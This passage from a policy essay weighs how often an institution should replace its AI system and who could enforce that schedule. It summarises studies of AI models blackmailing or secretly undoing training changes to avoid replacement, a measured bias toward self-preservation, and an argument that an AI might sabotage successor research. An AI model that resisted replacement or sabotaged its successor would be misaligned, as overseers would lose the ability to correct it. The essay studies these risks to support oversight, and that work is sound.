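Newer models do much better on the test, and Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. The training method matters, though. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, its misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent, but it fell to about 3 percent when the training answers also included good ethical reasoning. Training on conversations in which a user asked for advice on a dilemma worked as well as the best of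 the similar scenarios, with about 1/28 as much text, and seemed to carry over better to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

A perfect score on a famous test is therefore weak evidence. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the 2025 scenarios on recent models. The models clearly refused to leak company secrets. On blackmail, they mostly refused or hedged, though a length limit cut off some answers. The paper concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

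Resistance can also be much milder than blackmail. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models oppose an upgrade that would replace them. Calling the successor a competitor raised this bias by 5 percentage points, while calling it a fine-tuned version of the same model lowered it by 8.7 points, or by 16.5 for models that reason at length before answering. Some bias remained even when models were directly told to accept replacement. Describing a truly redesigned successor as a continuation of the incumbent to reduce resistance would be a stretch, and an incumbent that noticed would have a reason to distrust later orders.

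*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new examples of models interfering with changes to AI systems. Recent models from six developers worked in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to make a training change to which the model had objected. One model often undid the change in secret. Several others blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures, and the model that acted secretly also remarked most often that it might be in a test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. For the health service, the open interventions may be almost as serious as the secret ones, because a corrigible system would state its objection and leave the training run alone.

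### Promises about retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons. Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose the chance to study them. Most speculatively, the models might have interests that count morally. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models.

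Keeping a model in service is harder than keeping its weights, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic has still made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying subscribers, and it made no such promise for later models.

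Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, objects to the safety reason for preserving weights. He argues that if people adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI system, they should never have deployed that system. He adds that if a model turns out after release to have extremely dangerous abilities, its developer should be free to destroy the weights before somebody steals them or the model copies itself elsewhere.

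Häggström's first point is right about the health service's founding but less useful in year 32, when the overseers already have a system. If a promise to store that system makes a handover even slightly smoother, the promise is worth the small effort of keeping it. A better reason to keep old weights is that the overseers need them to reverse a failed redesign and to compare versions after a run of patches. Häggström's second point seems decisive against an unconditional promise, but the overseers could promise secure storage unless a system proves too dangerous to keep.

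### An incumbent that declines to build its successor

Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI system able to improve itself will do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual reason, that a system can probably achieve more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that such a system would have strong reasons to hold back, the same ones people have to fear AI. A more capable successor with different goals would compete with it for resources and might destroy it.

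Salib argues that a system can't reliably avoid this by giving its successor the same training objective, because systems often learn goals that merely coincided with the objective in training. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Suppose a system trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the original objective, but its goal conflicts with the first system's.

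The outcome depends on the order in which AI systems become able to see this danger, improve themselves, and align a successor with their own goals. Salib expects them to gain these abilities in that order, because ordinary people can grasp the danger from films, few people can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, to the extent AI systems have a say, progress will level off around human ability until they or people solve alignment.

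The argument is weaker for improvements that need no new training, such as running a system faster or on more machines. Salib thinks even these might change its goals, but the danger looks much smaller. A more serious problem is that developers will keep the systems that help build successors when asked and retrain those that refuse, so the systems that do the work will be those that care least about preserving their goals. Experience so far also fits the prediction badly, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI help. However, those systems mostly work under human direction, and Salib's argument concerns systems that pursue goals of their own.

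If Salib is right and some later incumbent is reluctant to be redesigned, value drift would slow, because there would be fewer redesigns and the incumbent would insist on checking each one thoroughly. But it would also protect its current goals, including any that had already drifted. Salib notes that a system whose goals had changed through self-modification would not want to change them back.

The incumbent would count a successor as a failure whenever their values differed, even if the overseers wanted the difference. Suppose 8 percent of redesigns fail by this standard and 0.5 percent fail by the overseers' standard. Using the square-root formula, the incumbent would choose to redesign about every 126 years instead of every 32. By the overseers' figures, that doubles the chance of lasting failure over the three centuries from 9 to about 18 percent, and almost all of the 18 percent comes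 from ageing.

The overseers might not notice that the incumbent was controlling the pace of its own replacement. Salib suggests that AI systems could hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. If three candidates in a row failed, the overseers could not easily tell whether redesign was hard or the incumbent had sabotaged the work. They would need at least some candidates that the incumbent had no part in building or testing.

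The incumbent can report its doubts openly without making itself harder to replace. If it tells the overseers that it cannot verify how a candidate will treat refusals, but still helps build the candidate, they have the warning and can decide whether to replace the incumbent.

### Replacement on a fixed date

All this suggests replacing the system on a date set long in advance, partly so that everyone stays able to replace it. Nobody would have to prove that the current system had failed, which is hard when patients like it and its own advice is persuasive. Hospitals could plan their software around the date, and people would get used to systems being replaced. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after their release.

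Practicing replacement adds risk of its own if every rehearsal is a redesign. In the running case, shortening the interval from 32 to 16 years raises the chance of lasting failure from 9 to 11 percent if replacement always stays possible. If it doesn't, the result depends on how the chance of getting stuck grows with the wait. The figures below assume that this chance is one in ten after 32 years. If it grows with the square of the wait, it is under 3 percent after 16 years, and the shorter interval lowers the chance of lasting failure from 17 to 15 percent. If it grows only in proportion to the wait, the shorter interval raises the chance of lasting failure from 17 to 18 percent.

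Dependence on a system probably grows more than in proportion to its age, at least around the length of a career, when the last people who worked without it retire. But the gain from redesigning sooner is small and the assumption behind it is a guess, so the need for practice justifies only a modestly shorter interval.

Overseers can get most of the practice at switching systems without a redesign. The step risk comes mainly from instilling values in a new system, and a changeover drill can use one that has already passed its tests. Suppose the health service keeps the previous generation ready and runs on it for one week every year. Over a 32-year interval, the drills would expose patients to an ageing risk of about 0.03 percent, compared with a risk of 0.5 percent from one redesign. They would show which pharmacy programs rely on the current system's habits and give staff regular experience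 of working without it. A mistake in moving the records back and forth could still hurt someone, so the service might begin with one region.

The drills would also test whether the incumbent hands over when asked. A system could yield at every drill and resist only the real replacement, so the overseers should not let it know in advance which changeover will be permanent. A published date would reveal this. The overseers could instead publish a range of several years for the hospitals to plan around, and make any drill within it permanent if the successor is ready.

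A drill does not show that anyone can still build a good successor. For that, Forethought recommends preparing alternative specifications of behaviour before anyone needs them, along with matching training data and tests, smaller internal models trained on the alternatives, and limited public trials. Forethought is writing about the behaviour of present-day models, but the advice suits the health service well. Practice successors built this way would also give the overseers something to install if the incumbent had to be removed early.

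## Who could set and enforce the rate

The health service's overseers can publish a replacement schedule, but builders, ministers and neighbouring countries will sometimes have reasons to ignore it. Someone has to be able to detect and stop violations, and how hard that is depends partly on what the rule forbids.

### Four kinds of rule

A minimum interval forbids a new generation until a set time has passed since the last one. With a 16-year minimum, the service can redesign its system at most eighteen times in three centuries. This limits the drift that comes from repeated redesign. It does not limit staleness, because overseers can keep the first system forever without breaking the rule.

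A ceiling on capability forbids any system more able than an agreed level. It keeps a successor from becoming too capable for people to check, which limits how much can go wrong in one redesign, but it doesn't limit the number of redesigns below the ceiling. It also limits staleness if every country obeys it, because the service's system then cannot fall far behind its rivals. If only the service obeys, its lag can keep growing.

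A safety gate keeps a successor out of service until it passes certain tests. The gate lowers the risk of each redesign if the tests find the faults that matter, but it does not set the number of redesigns. A strict gate can also make staleness worse, because the current system stays in service until a successor passes.

A duty to replace sets a deadline for a successor to take over. Of the four rules, only this one limits the system's age. Used alone, it would probably increase drift, because the overseers would have to install the best candidate available on the day, however poor.

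In the running case, any interval between 16 and 63 years keeps the chance of lasting failure over the 300 years at or below 11 percent, compared with 9 percent at the best interval. A law could therefore set a minimum of 16 years and a deadline of 63, and let the overseers choose a date in between based on the evidence they have. This would forbid both repeated hasty redesigns and keeping the first system for all 300 years, which has a 37 percent chance of lasting failure.

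The gate and the deadline can conflict. If every candidate has failed by year 63, the overseers must either install a system they distrust or break the law. A better law would provide for this, for example by limiting the incumbent to recommending treatments rather than ordering them until a candidate passes.

### The proposals of late 2026

By December 2026, AI companies had proposed versions of some of these rules, though for the next few years rather than for centuries. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and cooperation with China on safety alongside continued export controls. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top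 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction from running away. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it contributes to the next.

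Anthropic's own 14-day wait runs from the end of training and applies to each model that advances the frontier, but safety work is exempt, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, when a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and The Straits Times reported that these staff found and fixed over 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

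A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. The reasoning is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would centre on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

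To set a ceiling, somebody has to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a measure called perplexity eight days earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, so a lower number means better prediction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the older model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newer one among 2.2.

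In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for tracking progress in prediction, because most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training in prediction. He wants developers to promise not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He did not propose a first limit or a date.

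Pachocki himself lists weaknesses in the measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers test on different texts, and the measure misses gains made after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Near that floor, a small drop in perplexity would mean a large jump in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger steps in ability.

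The second weakness has already had a large effect. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although they are nearly three years apart and most of the progress in that time came from later training. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Even so, one METR employee he quotes thinks perplexity would be a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

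Neither plan requires AI companies to replace their models. This is unsurprising, since in 2026 they do so voluntarily every few months.

### What a 90-day wait would do over 300 years

A waiting period limits how soon a new model may help build later ones, but it does not set a minimum interval between models. Suppose a company finishes a model every 30 days and each model has to wait 90 days. Its researchers can still use every model older than 90 days, so a new one arrives each month, built with help from one three or four generations older. Over 300 years, that makes about 3,650 generations.

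Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence that long. The exact figures depend on one speculative forecasting model, but the explanation for the short delays seems sound whatever the forecasting model.

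If a new generation followed every 90 days, there would be about 1,200 in 300 years. If each had a 0.1 percent risk of lasting failure, a fifth of the risk in the running case, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 30 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the builders could either keep the same risk per generation and make only about 51 generations, one every six years, or keep the 90-day schedule and cut the risk of each to about 0.004 percent, which nobody could confirm by counting failures.

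Most of the 1,200 systems would stay in the laboratory, and the health service would never install them. But if each model helps to train the next, a fault can pass between them even when only one model in a hundred ever runs a hospital. If faults take an average of ten years to show, as in the earlier rollback example, only about 2.4 percent of them would appear during the ninety-day wait.

Amodei intends the wait to keep an automated loop from speeding up faster than people can follow in the next few years, and these points don't count against it for that purpose. An institution that wants to limit drift over centuries needs a much longer interval that covers making successors as well as using them.

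### A developer that limits itself

A developer can see everything a rule on how often to redesign its AI would cover, including its training runs, chip use and staff projects. It can punish employees who break the rule, but nobody punishes the company for dropping it.

Competition gives a company a reason to keep its wait short. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that scale, a 14-day wait is manageable, but a 90-day wait could erase a company's whole lead. This probably explains why Anthropic has adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it recommends, and why Amodei wants a law that would bind everyone at once. OpenAI, which paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage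 and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

Rivals are still releasing models, including four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's answer to this problem is what Amodei calls a Race to the Top, in which good practices spread because they attract people. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access. I expect this to work best for practices that companies can adopt without giving up much, but delaying a new model means giving up a lot.

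Outsiders also cannot easily check a voluntary pause. Anthropic says it moved pretraining from November to January, but only the company knows when the work would otherwise have begun. From outside, a delay caused by late chips looks the same as one chosen out of caution. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference by reading the plans made before the delay, and METR has been assessing Anthropic since October. Mowshowitz doubts that the access is as full as the companies promised, because even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to hide. A rule based on recorded dates, such as a minimum number of years between changeovers, would be easier to check than a delay measured against an unpublished plan.

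A company's promise also lasts only as long as its leaders and owners support it. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so many of its owners are now investors who can sell their shares if caution costs too much. The health service needs a promise that still holds in year 200, and by then the company that built its AI may have merged with a rival or gone bankrupt.

### A national regulator

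A government can demand records, inspect data centres, question staff under oath, and fine or close a company. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models, with the power to block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's plan would depend on an agreement among laboratories, and does not specify who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

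A regulator would need a way to tell when a wait began. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests one. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, or copies of the model, and sends an auditor a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Even a tiny change to the weights gives a different hash, and the auditor does not need to see the weights. The developer may use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing its hash. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

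The post rejects a stricter rule under which the wait would also block training of the next checkpoint, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in method would pile up during the wait and arrive together, making the next step larger. The health service's overseers face a much bigger version of this problem, since 32 years of improvements would go into the successor at once.

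For the service, filing hashes would prove that the system in the hospitals is the one that passed review. It would not show how much a declared patch had changed the system's behaviour, so the overseers would still need to compare the patched system with the stored version on protected cases.

Companies can also follow a regulator's rules without serving the rules' purpose. Mowshowitz worries that developers could game risk reports, and claims that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as the real one. He still supports the audits, but asks how a regulator would enforce them.

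The opposite worry is that companies will use the regulator against their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. He quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who also thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company's mission hypocritical because it builds the technology it warns about.

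The content of the proposals is better evidence than the sincerity of the people making them, since sincere people can write rules that suit them. A company that wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields anyone who complies with it. Amodei opposes both. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier also slows the leaders most and gives followers time to catch up. The charge of self-interest fits compulsory audits better, because a large company can spread the cost over more revenue.

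Freedom Bunker reports a different criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who says that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the power to switch it off. In the health service's case, the government might own the hospitals, employ the regulator and want a cheaper system before the next election. A regulator that answers to the same minister as the hospitals would have little reason to enforce a minimum interval against that minister, so the country would need to place it somewhere more independent, perhaps under the courts.

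### A treaty

A national regulator cannot bind builders in a neighbouring country, but a treaty could. A treaty could also slow the rivals that make the service's own system out of date, though it would not reduce drift in that system.

In the debates of 2026, the usual argument against slowing down was that China would not. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can still take reasonable precautions, since it has other means of holding China back, such as limits on chip exports, and a lead that he puts at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait causes a delay of about four months, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. That might be worthwhile, but a country can give up its lead only once, so a limit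 meant to last for centuries has to bind its rivals too.

They would have to be able to check on each other. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to use records of the training run to show how those weights were produced. Governments would also track chips as they left the factory, so that nobody could assemble a hidden data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods of checking, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but that engineers have yet to build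 or stress-test some of the technology.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than slow its pace. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a high-end chip from 2022. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, as a last resort, destroying the chips.

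A limit on calculations weakens as methods improve. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a training run that needs a thousand times the limit today would fit under it in ten years. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient or compliance harder to verify. Enforcing this means monitoring scientists as well as machines, and a treaty that did so for 300 years would have to regulate a large part of computer science.

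The two countries would still have reasons to cheat, because a secret successor could give either one a large advantage in a war or a trade dispute. Small changes would be the hardest to detect. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a small amount of extra training can alter a model's values broadly, and counting chips would not reveal that. An inspector can probably confirm that nobody is training a giant model, but is much less likely to be able to confirm that nobody has modified an old model until it is effectively a new one.

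The health service has the advantage that neighbouring countries would notice if it replaced the system running all its hospitals, because the new software and staff retraining would be public. They wouldn't need to inspect any chips. They might still mistake a relabelled old system for a successor, or a heavily patched one for the original.

### The AI system as its own enforcer

The overseers might ask the incumbent AI to enforce the schedule. It would know a lot about its successor's development because it would be doing some of the work, and it could decline to help if the builders began too early. But it has no legitimate power to punish anyone, and Salib's argument suggests it might have its own reason to delay a successor whose values differ from its own.

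A system that enforced the schedule against its overseers would also no longer be corrigible. If they concluded in year 20 that it had begun to drift and must be replaced, it should help them replace it, even if the published minimum were longer. The incumbent can therefore safely keep the records and report any breach it sees to several bodies at once, so that no single official can suppress the report, but it should leave stopping the breach to people.

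### How long rules last

Every human enforcer considered so far would have to keep working for 300 years, and few institutions have lasted that long. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions written since 1789 typically last about nineteen years. Only about one in five reaches fifty. If the health service's rule lasted no better, it would have about a 30 percent chance of still being in force at the first replacement in year 32, and almost no chance of lasting 300 years. The oldest written national constitution usually counted as still in force, that of the United States, dates from 1789.

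These figures are for whole constitutions, and a new one often keeps much of the old, so the overseers can learn more from what makes constitutions last than from the average. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if people can amend them without great difficulty, if many groups helped write them, and if they are detailed. A rule on redesign could follow this by letting a later parliament change the number of years through an ordinary but slow procedure, giving patients and hospital staff a part in drafting the rule, and spelling out when a run of patches counts as a redesign.

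Arms control offers closer examples of a limit on technology. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of the three has openly broken that agreement since. Other countries could detect a forbidden test from far away by its fallout. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers tested underground more often after 1963 than they had tested anywhere before. Like a waiting period for AI models, the treaty restricted one kind of activity without capping the total.

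New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so the treaty relied on inspectors. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, which the United States could no longer check in the same way. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready.

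A minimum interval between successors looks more like the warhead limit than the test ban, because builders can train a successor out of sight. A rule on when a successor may take over the hospitals looks more like the test ban, because everybody can see a takeover. If the overseers can get only one of these rules into a treaty, they should probably choose the second, although it would allow rivals to build successors and keep them in reserve.

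The risk after a rule lapses also depends on which rule it is. In the running case, the chance of lasting failure would be 37 percent if the service lost its deadline and never replaced the system. If it lost its minimum interval and builders installed a redesigned system every year, the chance would be about 78 percent, at the same risk per redesign. Smaller, more frequent redesigns might each be safer, though. At a 0.1 percent risk each, yearly redesigns would give about a 26 percent chance of lasting failure, and losing the deadline would be worse. The overseers would have to know how risk depends on the size of a redesign before deciding which rule to protect more heavily.

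### An enforcer that cannot fail

The most reliable enforcer would be a single dominant institution that used AI systems for monitoring. It could see every training run and punish anyone who broke the schedule, and no rival would push it to cheat. But its leaders might still change the schedule to suit themselves, and nobody could stop them. This is an extreme form of Le Pogam's worry about officials.

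An institution that can hold a schedule steady for centuries can probably hold other things steady too. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes essentially the same powers as a way to fix an institution's values, good or bad, for a very long time. Suppose the service's founding rules deny transplants to people born abroad, and ordinary politics has an even chance of correcting such an injustice in any forty years. The injustice then has about a half-percent chance of lasting 300 years. If an enforcer guarded the founding values along with the schedule, the injustice would be close to certain to last that long. Ordinary politics can also introduce new injustices, but people can correct those too.

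The overseers can reduce this danger by giving the enforcer control over dates only. It could block a changeover that came too early or demand one that was overdue, but would have no say in the successor's values. A separate body whose members change would make the judgement at the safety gate, which does concern values. This split would not help much against an enforcer strong enough to ignore it, so the country should also avoid giving the enforcer more surveillance and force than a rule about dates requires.

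Another safeguard is to let the rule expire. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, so that no generation could bind the next. If the service's rule lapsed every 30 years unless parliament renewed it, it would need nine renewals to last 300 years. If one renewal in twenty failed, the chance of all nine succeeding would be 63 percent. Renewing every 60 years would take four renewals and raise the chance to 81 percent, but some people would live their whole adult lives under a rule they never had the chance to vote on.
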